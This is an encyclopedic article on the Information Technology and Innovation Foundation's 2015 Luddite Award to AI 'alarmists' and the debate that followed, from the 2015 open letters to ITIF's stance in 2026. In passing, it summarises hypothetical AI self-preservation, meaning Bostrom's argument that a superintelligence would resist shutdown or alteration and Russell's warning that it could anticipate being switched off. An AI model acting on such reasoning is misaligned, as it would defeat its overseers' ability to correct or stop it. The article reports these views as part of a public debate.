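# The 2015 Luddite Award to Artificial Intelligence "Alarmists"

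## What the award was and how it came to be given

The Luddite Award was a mock prize for opponents of new technology, loosely called Luddites after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, D.C., picked ten nominees for 2015 and let the public choose the winner in an online poll. In January 2016 it gave the award to people it called "alarmists", who had warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring disaster on humanity. The two it named were Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

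The award consisted of a short report, a web poll and a few press releases, but it matters more for the argument it started. ITIF and its critics disagreed about whether people who warn of catastrophe from AI are hostile to technology at all, whether such warnings reduce the field's funding and public support, and whether 2015 was far too early to worry. People continued to debate all three questions after the award.

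### ITIF and the first round

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and was its president when it gave the award. He had earlier been a vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, where he directed a project on technology and the "new economy", according to EDA's *Robert Atkinson*, a profile on the website of the US Economic Development Administration. ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan and holds that innovation is "almost always a force for good". It wants the government to fund research and adopt new technology itself, and it has lobbied for large federal programmes. This helps to explain why Atkinson worried so much about public research budgets when he turned to AI.

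ITIF's money comes from companies, foundations and individuals. It publishes the names of those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The 2026 version of its *Our Supporters* lists about sixty, mostly large companies and trade associations. Many are drug makers and telecoms firms, and several have a direct stake in AI: Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA. Musk's SpaceX is also listed. ITIF does not publish the amounts, and the 2026 list does not show who its donors were in 2015, when Anthropic did not yet exist. ITIF was a fairly small organisation in 2015, with revenue of about $3.4 million. Its dependence on technology companies is a reason to check its claims about technology policy carefully, but does not show whether those claims are wrong.

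ITIF launched the award on 5 January 2015, with nominees for 2014. Atkinson wrote the accompanying report, which criticised "neo-Luddism", ITIF's name for present-day ideas and policies that it believes hold back innovation. ITIF (2015) said that it wanted to educate the public and policymakers by highlighting the worst examples. The ten nominees included the National Rifle Association (for opposing "smart guns", which fire only for an authorised user), the Vermont legislature (for requiring labels on genetically modified food), the French government (for stopping Amazon from shipping books free of charge) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (for its position on health IT). One entry criticised "media and pundits" for claiming that robots were killing jobs, but nobody was nominated for saying that AI might kill people.

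The winners were Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, four states that had stopped Tesla from opening its own stores and selling cars directly to buyers. Green Car Reports quoted ITIF's complaint that such laws protected franchised car dealers at the expense of innovation and competition. ITIF announced on 5 February 2015 that the states had received 34 percent of the vote, ahead of the National Rifle Association with 27 percent and the campaign group Stop Smart Meters with 15 percent. Nearly 1,600 people voted through the survey website SurveyMonkey, according to HuffPost's *Anti-Tesla States Jabbed With Luddite 'Award'*, so the winning entry received about 540 votes.

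Atkinson told HuffPost that he hoped to put pressure on lawmakers, and that people in New Jersey or Texas might vote a little differently at the next election. On 18 March 2015 New Jersey's governor signed a law that let Tesla open up to four dealerships, and ITIF withdrew the state's award the same day. The award probably had little to do with the change, since the State Assembly had passed the bill unanimously late in 2014, before ITIF published its nominees. Still, the episode suggests how ITIF meant the prize to work. ITIF would criticize a specific law and withdraw the award if the state changed it. It is less clear what the following year's winners could have done to have their award withdrawn, because they had passed no law and blocked no product. Musk was the best-known of those winners, ten months after ITIF had withdrawn New Jersey's award over its treatment of his own company.

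### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

This kind of public worry about AI was fairly new, and much of it went back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom used the term for a machine intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. He argued that such a machine could pursue almost any goal, including one its makers had specified badly. Whatever the goal, the machine would have reasons to resist being switched off or altered, because either would keep it from achieving that goal. Since it would be much more capable than people, they might not get a second try. The book is long, and its claims are heavily qualified.

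At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat and said that "we are summoning the demon". He compared developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The following summer, CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) presented the two statements together, as most coverage did by then, and added Hawking's later prediction that intelligent machines could outpace people within a hundred years. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had also voiced concern.

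Many AI researchers signed something much milder. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, organised two open letters on AI in 2015. Later accounts often confuse what the two sets of signatories wanted.

More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the January letter about research by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose advisers included Hawking and Musk. Those two were early signatories, as were Bostrom, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's Peter Norvig, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they wrote that the potential benefits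 of AI were "huge" and that researchers should study how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They asked the field to work on the benefit of AI to society as well as on making AI more capable, a request Gizmodo quoted at the time. They called this work "important and timely" and said that people could start on it straight away.

A longer document with the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), came with the letter and gave examples of suitable projects in economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, slow down or regulate AI research, and they did not talk about demons. By the time the journal *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*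 (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed it.

The July letter did ask for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". FLI and its allies announced the letter on 28 July 2015, at the opening of a large international AI conference. Autonomous weapons, which campaigners and the press call "killer robots", select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories gave the example of armed quadcopters, small drones that could search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015), they excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make all the targeting decisions for them. They thought autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and feared an arms race. They cited the treaties on space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers as precedents for a ban. A supporter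 writing in The Conversation (2015) stressed that armies could keep whatever defensive technology they liked.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2015), 20,171 people signed the July letter, including 2,981 researchers in AI or robotics. The letter called for a weapons ban and had nothing to do with superintelligence. A quadcopter does not need general intelligence to recognise faces, so someone could coherently support the ban while thinking Bostrom's worries absurd, or share those worries and oppose the ban. ITIF seems to have recognised this difference, since in December it made the weapons campaigners and the "alarmists" separate nominees.

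### The panel of June 2015

ITIF had taken up the subject well before it drew up that list. On 30 June 2015 it held a public discussion in Washington called *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* Atkinson spoke, and so did four guests:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI.
- Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on how to make advanced AI safe.
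- Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who builds mobile robots.
- Ronald Arkin, a roboticist and associate dean at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

FLI had ties to two of the guests. Russell sat on its board, and both he and Veloso had grants from it, as Krakovna (2015) noted in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* on FLI's website. Veloso's grant does not seem to have made her agree with FLI, since she was among the least worried people in the room.

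Russell made the case for concern in the most detail, comparing his field to a driver heading for a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. Atkinson had suggested that the danger was limited because nobody knew how to build a machine with intentions of its own. Russell answered that intentions did not matter. A system that takes in more information than people do and looks further ahead, he said, will be better at achieving its goals than they are at achieving theirs, which is a problem if the goals differ even slightly. They probably will differ, because people cannot state their values well enough to write them down for a machine. He mentioned King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015) reported his argument that switching the machine off might not help either, because a superintelligent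 system would have foreseen that move.

Russell still wanted AI research to continue, according to a second report in CIO, with the option of halting it before things got out of hand. Soares also said the call to action was "not, 'Stop doing AI.'" He objected that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable, while very little went into making them conform to human goals.

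Arkin mostly criticized his own profession. "We are an arrogant crew," he said of roboticists and AI researchers, and he wanted policymakers and others involved. After the event he told FedScoop (*Is artificial intelligence a threat?*) that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should have to describe the social implications of their work, though no ethics panel would review what they wrote. Veloso thought the whole prospect was remote. She said robots might play football very well by 2050 and still be unable to scramble an egg or walk down a corridor. She compared AI to text messaging, which kills people when drivers do it but which nobody proposes to abolish. She too wanted research on safety and on how robots and people could live together.

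Atkinson's position was less simple than the later award might suggest. He expected "incredibly intelligent machines" but thought machines with intentionality were a very long way off, and he wanted to double or triple spending on AI research. ITIF's own account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, reports that he also agreed that work on safety should be happening now. According to CIO, he accepted that society should turn down even an important benefit if the risk was too high. He objected to talk of doomsday, arguing that politicians and journalists would seize on it and cut the funding. He did not object to scientists saying that they were building safety in and were fairly sure it would work.

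According to InsideSources, Atkinson then told his guests that their earlier statements had suggested to policymakers and the media "that we could all die". FedScoop reported that he accused some of the panellists of advocating Luddism. The InsideSources reporter observed that none of them had argued against AI research or denied its benefits. Soares replied to Atkinson that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would matter enormously. He partly agreed with Atkinson about the press, saying that he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

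The range "anywhere from 5 to 150 years", which ITIF presented as the panellists' disagreement about when superhuman machine intelligence would arrive, probably came from Soares alone. IDG News Service quoted him directly, offering it half in jest as his idea of a bold prediction. If so, the range shows how unsure one person was, and it makes the warnings look less like a firm forecast of imminent doom. The panel did divide over timing, but less neatly. Veloso and Atkinson thought such machines very distant, while Russell said that breakthroughs could come at any time.

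By the summer of 2015, Atkinson had heard the case for concern in person from two of its main advocates and had agreed with them about safety research. When ITIF published its nominees that December, Russell and Tegmark (2015) brought up the filmed discussion in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*.

### The vote

ITIF announced the ten nominees for 2015 on Monday 21 December and opened the poll the same day. The award, ITIF said, recognised the year's "most egregious example" of a government, organisation or individual holding back technological innovation. The nominees, in no particular order, were:

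1. "Alarmists", among them Musk and Hawking, who warned of an AI apocalypse.
2. Advocates of a ban on killer robots, among them Hawking again and the linguist Noam Chomsky.
3. Vermont and other states that limited automatic licence-plate readers.
4. Europe, China and others that favoured taxi drivers over the users of ride-sharing services.
5. The US paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling.
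6. California's governor, for vetoing radio-frequency identification tags in driving licences.
7. Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science".
8. The Federal Communications Commission, for limiting innovation in broadband.
9. The Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food.
10. Ohio and other states that banned red-light cameras.

Most of the entries resembled those of the year before: a government or a lobby had blocked a particular product or practice. *Did These States Help Stifle Innovation in 2015?* (2015), from Route Fifty, which covers state and local government, focused on four states from the list and opened with them. The AI "alarmists" were different because ITIF had nominated them for what they said, on the theory that such talk later leads to lost funding. The group was also loosely defined. The press release named Musk and Hawking, while The Kurzweil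 Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) listed Gates with them on the same day.

Voting ran for about a month. On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the "alarmists" had come first with 27 percent, and described them as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries". It did not say how many people had voted or how the other nine had done, so the margin of victory is unclear. For the first round, ITIF had published the shares of the top three, and HuffPost had reported the turnout. If about as many people voted this time, which is only a guess, 27 percent would be roughly 430 people.

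Even a full set of figures would be weak evidence of public opinion, because the voters chose themselves. Some presumably followed ITIF's work, and others came because someone had pointed them to the page. During the first round, a post on a forum for Tesla enthusiasts, *Michigan, New Jersey, Texas and Arizona named as finalists*, reported that ITIF welcomed votes from the public, and Tesla's opponents won. No weighting could make such voters representative of Americans, or of people who know about AI. ITIF had also picked the candidates and written the case against each one. Its introduction to the nominee report asked readers who had "done the most to smash the engines of innovation", which implied that all ten nominees had harmed innovation to some degree.

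Within those limits, 27 percent shows that the entry stood out to the people who voted, since ten nominees with equal support would have had 10 percent each. Voters may have found ITIF's argument persuasive, or they may have recognised two very famous names among entries about subjects such as paper manufacturers and traffic cameras. Nearly three quarters of them chose another nominee. Some of those may have voted for the killer-robot campaigners, which would put the combined share for the two AI entries above 27 percent, but ITIF's announcement doesn't give the figures needed to calculate it.

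ITIF itself nominated the "alarmists" and gave the reasons for nominating them. The nomination and those reasons are better evidence of what the award meant than the poll is. ITIF has since dropped the award.

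## ITIF's case against the AI warnings

ITIF's complaint about the "alarmists" grew out of a view of economic growth that Atkinson had held since at least 2006, when he published a book presenting "innovation economics" as the answer to the failures of both left and right. In this view, new technology is the main source of rising living standards, and it also brings better health, a cleaner environment and wider access to information. A society that will not take risks on new technology can therefore expect to stagnate. ITIF called raising living standards quickly, so that all households earn high incomes, one of the central challenges of the time.

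Atkinson (2023) later told US senators that innovation had raised American productivity about sevenfold since 1900, so that an average worker now produces more in an hour than a worker then produced in almost a full day. If innovation matters that much, anyone who slows it does harm, even though the victims are hard to identify. People who notice a factory closing do not notice when a medicine arrives ten years later than it could have.

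ITIF thought that a growing number of people, whom it called neo-Luddites, were slowing innovation, some out of economic interest and some out of ideology. Atkinson wrote that they had replaced sledgehammers with something more powerful, "bad ideas", which they used to persuade the public and policymakers that innovation causes social and economic problems. He argued that innovation solves these problems. The neo-Luddites' targets ranged from genetically modified crops to internet apps and "even productivity itself". ITIF wanted people to replace this outlook with "an attitude of risk-taking and faith in the future".

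According to Price's Guardian report, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, ITIF defined a Luddite as someone who "seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". A state that bans red-light cameras clearly fits this definition, but a physicist who tells an interviewer that machines may one day outpace people fits it only if the interview helps hold back new technology. ITIF therefore had to explain how such warnings would do that.

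### The argument about AI

The press quoted much of ITIF's entry on the "alarmists" in December 2015, and the wording given here comes from those reports. Price printed the longest passage and The Kurzweil Library added the lines about research money. Together with ITIF's statement when it announced the winner, they give an argument in five steps:

1. Present AI systems are narrow. ITIF's examples were Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, and the Nest thermostat, which learns when a household wants heat. Anyone who thinks such devices will take over the world has misunderstood what AI is.
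2. Machines with full autonomy may never exist. If they do, they are "more like a century than a decade" away, so it is premature to worry about them.
3. Talk of doomsday frightens the public and legislators.
4. Frightened legislators cut the money for AI research, or leave only the money for research on controlling AI.
5. Society then loses growth, jobs, higher wages and advances in fields such as medicine.

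ITIF argued for the claim about narrow systems with examples that were fair for 2015. A thermostat that has learned a family's habits cannot use that knowledge for anything else. But Bostrom, Musk and Hawking were talking about future machines, so a thermostat's limits count against their warnings only if those machines are very far off.

ITIF mostly asserted its position on that question. The quoted passages contain no survey of researchers, no forecast and no account of which discoveries were still missing. ITIF wrote that it "should not be debatable" that full autonomy was far off, six months after it had hosted a debate on the subject at which Russell said that breakthroughs could come at any time. It is also unclear whether the century estimate was for the kind of machine Bostrom warned about. ITIF wrote of Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, "becoming self-aware",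 and said that Bostrom expected superintelligent machines to "seek to enslave or exterminate us", but his argument about badly specified goals requires neither self-awareness nor hostility.

ITIF gave some support for the claim that doomsday talk frightens people. Atkinson pointed out that "paranoia about evil machines" had been part of popular culture for more than 200 years, and listed three films from the past year with digital villains. This shows that Musk and Hawking could feed a fear that already existed. It also raises a difficulty for ITIF, because those 200 years include nearly all of the industrial growth it celebrates, and the fear evidently did not prevent that growth. ITIF's best answer would be that scientists are more believable than films. A legislator may find it harder to ignore Stephen Hawking than a cartoonish robot, and the fame of these "respected luminaries", as ITIF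 called them, made their remarks worth a nomination.

To explain how fear of AI could lead to lost funding, Atkinson asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". A cautious politician might plausibly think this way, but Atkinson named no politician who had, and no programme that had lost money. In December he wrote that the negative campaign "could potentially" dry up funding. By January, ITIF was saying that doomsday scenarios were "likely to erode support" for research, development and adoption, and had added private investment to what was at risk. It cited no new evidence for this firmer claim.

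The exception for research on "how to control, rather than enable AI" seems to conflict with Atkinson's agreement at the June panel that work on safety should be happening. He probably wanted safety work in addition to ordinary AI research and feared that it would replace that research. With a fixed budget, funding safety work would leave less money for people who build AI systems.

The last step of ITIF's argument, the harm to society, was the best supported because it could draw on the general case for innovation. If AI is useful, having less of it or having it later makes people worse off, though ITIF did not say by how much. Gizmodo quoted ITIF making a similar complaint that the campaign against autonomous weapons also worked against innovations "that will improve human lives".

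ITIF's argument is most persuasive as a comparison of the warnings' benefits and harms. If dangerous machines are a century away and nobody yet knows what they will look like, a warning in 2015 does almost no good, and even a modest loss of research money outweighs the benefit. But if such machines might arrive in a few decades, an early warning could be worth some lost funding. And if legislators ignore the warnings, even a mistaken one does very little harm. ITIF therefore had to be right about both the timing and the politics, the parts of its case that it supported least.

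### The people and their effect

In the January statement, Atkinson called Musk and Hawking pioneers of science and technology. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," he said. But he accused them of having "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by "demonizing AI in the popular imagination". The US Constitution uses the phrase "aid and comfort" in its definition of treason to describe helping the enemy.

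Atkinson said much the same to the technology news site CNET. In remarks that ITIF reproduced, he called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" but said he was still helping the Luddite community. Atkinson thought it was perfectly fine to say that people should develop AI safely and responsibly. "The problem is their tone scares people," he said.

This position was softer than ITIF's in December, when Atkinson said that neo-Luddites "want to foil technological innovation". That claim about motive fitted Musk badly. The Kurzweil Library and Gizmodo both noted at the time that ITIF had not mentioned OpenAI, the non-profit AI research company that Musk had just helped to found with $1 billion in commitments. In January Atkinson said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe. He called this an "obvious irony", but said that Musk's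 talk of "summoning the demon" took "us two steps back". It is not known whether the press criticism led Atkinson to mention Musk's investment.

ITIF judged people by their effect, so it could answer the obvious objection that Musk builds electric cars and rockets. An enthusiast for technology can harm it by accident. But the whole case then depended on how other people had reacted to the warnings, and nobody can settle that by studying what Musk and Hawking said or believed.

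The objection to tone also covers less than it first seems to. It fits Musk's demon, which he could have left out without changing his point, much better than it fits the calmly worded research letter of January 2015. Only scientists who are fairly sure that their safety work will succeed can adopt the reassuring tone that Atkinson had asked for at the June panel, and no tone could make Soares's five percent chance of extinction reassuring.

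### The report of June 2016

Five months after the award, Atkinson (2016) set out his views more fully in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*. He described a "diverse cast of critics" moved by fear of technology, opportunism or ignorance. He thought people were close to accepting the critics' stories as true, because the public understood AI poorly and the media wanted clicks. He answered five "myths", only the last of which was about extinction. In a HuffPost opinion piece based on the report, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, he attached names to the myths, listing Bostrom, Musk, Gates and Hawking alongside economists and journalists who worried about ordinary harms.

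The first myth was that AI will destroy most jobs. Atkinson quoted Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had written that workers were "losing the race against the machine". He replied that nearly all AI does one thing well, whereas most jobs involve many tasks, and that slow productivity growth in the United States showed how hard it is to automate work. Even a more capable AI would not cause mass unemployment, he argued, because when a firm needs fewer workers, its costs fall and the savings reach people as lower prices or higher wages. People spend that money on other goods and services, which creates jobs in those industries.

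Atkinson expected AI to raise productivity growth only "modestly", yet he wrote that developing it more slowly would have an "enormous" cost. Both can be true, but only over a long period. If AI added half a percentage point to growth every year, incomes after fifty years would be about 28 percent higher than without it. If a scare delayed this by a year, those incomes would be only about half a percent lower. The "alarmists" would have to hold AI back for decades to cause the enormous loss Atkinson had in mind.

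He dealt more briefly with the next three:

- **AI will make people stupid.** The writer Nicholas Carr had warned that automation takes a toll on people's talents. Atkinson answered that some skills always fade, as horse riding did after the car, and that new ones replace them. Automated systems would make fewer errors than people, "otherwise they will not be used".
- **AI will destroy privacy.** Existing laws on data would apply to AI as well, and Congress could forbid government agencies to collect whatever it did not want them to have. Atkinson considered this a question about policy and not about technology.
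- **AI will enable bias and abuse.** Atkinson accepted that organisations could use AI unethically and that data from the real world may reflect bias. He thought that AI would still be less biased than human decision-makers in most cases.

The fifth myth was that smart machines will take over and perhaps exterminate the human race. Atkinson found it sad that people were taking "sci-fi claims" seriously, and said we would be lucky if machines became "smart enough to make us a sandwich". This time he gave reasons for thinking the danger remote. He argued that silicon chips were no longer gaining speed as quickly as before, and that progress in AI was relatively modest outside deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. He added that minds and machines are completely different systems, so even major advances in computing were "highly unlikely" to produce a machine with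 human intellect, imagination or adaptability. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had advised him on the report, as saying that people see a machine do one task well and wrongly assume it has broader competence.

These reasons are better than the bare assertion of December 2015. The point about competence is especially good, since a person who plays chess well can usually also make a sandwich, and a chess computer cannot. But the exception for deep learning turned out to be large, because the language models of the 2020s came from that method. At the June 2015 panel, Atkinson had expected "incredibly intelligent machines" at some point, but a year later he thought it unlikely that anyone could build a machine of even human-level intelligence.

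He also argued that if someone did build one, people would stay in control of it. He saw AI systems as tools that "are no different than shovels or tractors", and thought people would keep control because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe" and their benefits outweigh their costs, as with every other technology on the market. He applied the same reasoning to errors, expecting buyers to reject any system that did worse than a person.

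This argument has considerable merit, because companies that sell dangerous products lose customers and face lawsuits, and they usually find out about defects while they can still fix them. But it applies to AI only if builders can tell whether a machine is safe before they depend on it. Russell warned at the June panel that they might discover a badly chosen goal too late to switch the machine off. A shovel has no goal, so comparing advanced AI to one leaves out the feature that worried Russell. Atkinson did not address this point in the report's executive summary.

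Atkinson argued that policy should, as a general rule, follow the "innovation principle" rather than the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restricting a technology before anyone has proven the harm. Under the innovation principle, governments should presume that AI will be fundamentally good and address its risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology". He accepted that AI would produce both false alarms and missed cases, but expected it to prevent many more mistakes than it made.

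The principle suits technologies whose failures are limited and visible. A tractor that overturns may kill its driver, and the manufacturer can then change the design. Waiting for such evidence means that some people die, but it also avoids banning useful machines over accidents that never happen. However, "if and when" could be too late for a danger that might leave nobody able to change the design. Atkinson again answered that such a danger was not realistic. His principle therefore gives him no independent reason to dismiss the warnings, because he had to dismiss them before he could apply it.

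Atkinson still ended by asking policymakers for "significantly" more support for AI research, including research to make AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". This is consistent with the innovation principle, because studying a risk doesn't slow a technology down the way a restriction does. The signatories of the January 2015 letter had asked for something similar. Atkinson also noted that Musk feared AI "especially if actions are not taken" to keep it under human control, which makes Musk's warning sound like an argument for the research Atkinson wanted to fund.

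### From the pause letter to 2026

In March 2023 FLI published another open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause development of their most advanced systems for six months. Musk signed it. Daniel Castro, who directed ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, replied that fears about out-of-control AI were out of control. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, he said that the critics had "no evidence" that large language models, systems such as GPT-4 that learn from huge amounts of text, posed an unprecedented existential risk. "Skynet is not on the horizon," he added. He argued that the risk for most people was that AI would be adopted too late to improve health care, help with climate change and prevent accidents. In an interview for the newsletter post *No to the AI Pause*, he attributed the letter to "Elon Musk and his acolytes".

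Much of this could have appeared in the 2015 nomination, but ITIF's case was simpler to make in 2023. Earlier, it had to argue that a remark about demons could frighten legislators into cutting research funding. The pause letter's signatories openly called for a halt to some AI development, so Castro could object to the request itself. He also argued that a pause would let China gain an advantage, a point missing from the award. Axios contrasted his reply with the case for a pause and described ITIF as "industry-funded". ITIF reprinted the passage as *AI's Great "Pause" Debate* (2023).

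That autumn, Atkinson repeated the older argument in a written briefing on employment for the AI Insight Forum, a series of US Senate meetings on AI. He wrote that fearful speculation was untrue and would "fuel opposition to AI progress", and cited as evidence the pause letter and a Vox article that made the case for slowing AI down. Both are real examples of opposition, but neither is a government decision. He said it was "as if a collective panic" had seized many "experts" (the quotation marks around "experts" are his). He called language models "just software", better than anything before but limited, and rejected the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was imminent. He conceded that language models might affect some knowledge jobs more than ITIF's 2018 analysis had suggested.

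ITIF made its most careful statement on existential risk five weeks later, in a session on "doomsday scenarios" at the same forum. Omaar (2023), a senior policy analyst at ITIF, described three ways in which very advanced AI could in theory destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential. Developers could build a system that behaves harmfully in ways they did not intend. A terrorist group or rogue state could use AI to design a pathogen. Or AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers, for example by locating the weapons one side would need to strike back.

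Like Atkinson, Omaar objected to the language of the debate. The investor Ian Hogarth had written of "God-like AI", and she thought that such religious metaphors polarise people and hinder honest work on the risks. She compared the fear of AI to the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and stopping physics research because of that fear would have been a mistake. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because physicists knew that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without harm, and there has been no comparable natural test of AGI.

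But Omaar did not conclude that the risk was imaginary. She wrote that some experts warned of AGI and others dismissed the danger, and that since policymakers could not know who was right, they would have to "contend with the potential risks". She did not assume that anyone would build AGI soon, but she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, take reports from companies and whistleblowers, and plan what to do if anyone built it.

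This is a considerable change from 2015, when ITIF wrote that it should not even be open to debate that autonomous machines were a long way off. It also fills a gap in the innovation principle. A government that plans to deal with risks when they arise needs a way to detect them, and Omaar's institute would have provided one. The institute would not have worked on making AGI safe, which she considered a separate task.

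ITIF has continued to make its economic argument. In November 2025 its president, Atkinson, publicly disagreed with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had called for government intervention in the industry. ITIF quoted Atkinson as saying that even if half of all entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared over five years, this "supposed AI job apocalypse" would equal about six weeks of normal labour-market turnover. Anthropic appears on ITIF's 2026 list of donors, so Atkinson was willing, at least in this case, to contradict a company that has supported ITIF.

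Castro succeeded Atkinson as president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). Under him ITIF still wants faster development and wider use of AI, but it worries about different obstacles. In October 2026 it warned that opposition to data centres had contributed to $260 billion in cancelled investments that year, which could lead to the loss of more than two million jobs. The projects that companies have abandoned are more direct evidence of this opposition than the public mood. ITIF has also become less sure about AI's effect on employment. A post of 5 November 2026, listed on ITIF's *Artificial Intelligence* page, calls for better federal statistics because policymakers lack the data to understand how AI is affecting jobs and wages.

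Later that month, Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) contrasted an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, who want to constrain the pace of AI development, with a coalition of pragmatists from both parties who want to speed up its adoption. Castro favoured the pragmatists, and wanted them to combine investment in research, infrastructure and training with "sensible safeguards". ITIF had worried in 2015 that a few famous people might one day frighten legislators into holding AI back, and by the end of 2026 it was arguing against legislators who wanted to do so.

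## The reply from AI researchers and risk advocates

Stuart Russell and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark answered ITIF on 24 December 2015, three days after it published its nominees and while voting was still open. The letters they were defending came from FLI, where Tegmark was president and Russell was on the scientific advisory board. They reduced ITIF's case to three claims: that the people promoting research on beneficial AI are Luddites, that an arms race in autonomous weapons is nothing to worry about, and that studying long-term safety is unnecessary and may cost the field money. They rejected all three in little more than a page. They also praised ITIF's "distinguished record" of arguing against policies that arise from ignorance of technology, and hoped it would go back to doing that.

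### Turing, Wiener and the charge of Luddism

Russell and Tegmark called the first claim "rather bizarre" because ITIF had named Gates and Musk, who were widely celebrated for driving innovation, and Musk's company had just landed a rocket. They added that Alan Turing, the father of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, the father of control theory, would by implication also be Luddites, because both had pointed out that superhuman AI could be a problem for humanity. They wrote that if all four men are Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning".

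Both pioneers had worried about this. Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people should feel humbled even if that worked. Russell quoted the passage in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Wiener warned in 1960 that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell quotes that line in a set of lecture slides, *AI*.

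This is a good answer to the label, since it shows that people can help create a technology and still worry about where it leads. But ITIF mainly objected to the effect of warnings on the public. Wiener's sentence probably didn't frighten any legislators, so Atkinson could admire it and still object to Musk's talk of a demon.

The eminence of the people who worried doesn't show that they were right, either. Russell likes to tell a story about Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours Leo Szilard had invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe used the story in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to warn against betting that a technology will never arrive. The story also shows that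 the most respected person in a field can be wrong about its future, as Turing could have been.

Russell and Tegmark again appealed to researchers' professional standing when they cited the thousands of AI researchers who had endorsed their "agenda" in two open letters. A researcher could sign the letter about research priorities without believing that superintelligence threatened anyone. The signatures are good evidence that many people in the field saw nothing anti-technology in safety research, but poor evidence of how many shared Bostrom's fears. Bostrom had asked about this more directly in a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be, on balance, bad or catastrophic for humanity.

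Russell and Tegmark then wrote that their goal was not to slow AI research but to ensure that it continued, by guaranteeing that AI stays beneficial. As evidence they cited $10 million from Musk for such research and $15 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But this $25 million for safety research is compatible with ITIF's prediction that alarm would leave funding only for work on controlling AI. The billion dollars for OpenAI, which Russell and Tegmark mentioned later in the piece, is a better answer to ITIF, because OpenAI intended to build AI systems.

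In his slides Russell made the same case by analogy, asking whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment. The comparison shows that he saw safety research as part of building the machine properly. It is less helpful for predicting what companies will do, because a fusion reactor doesn't work at all without containment, while a company can sell an AI system for years without anyone showing that it is safe.

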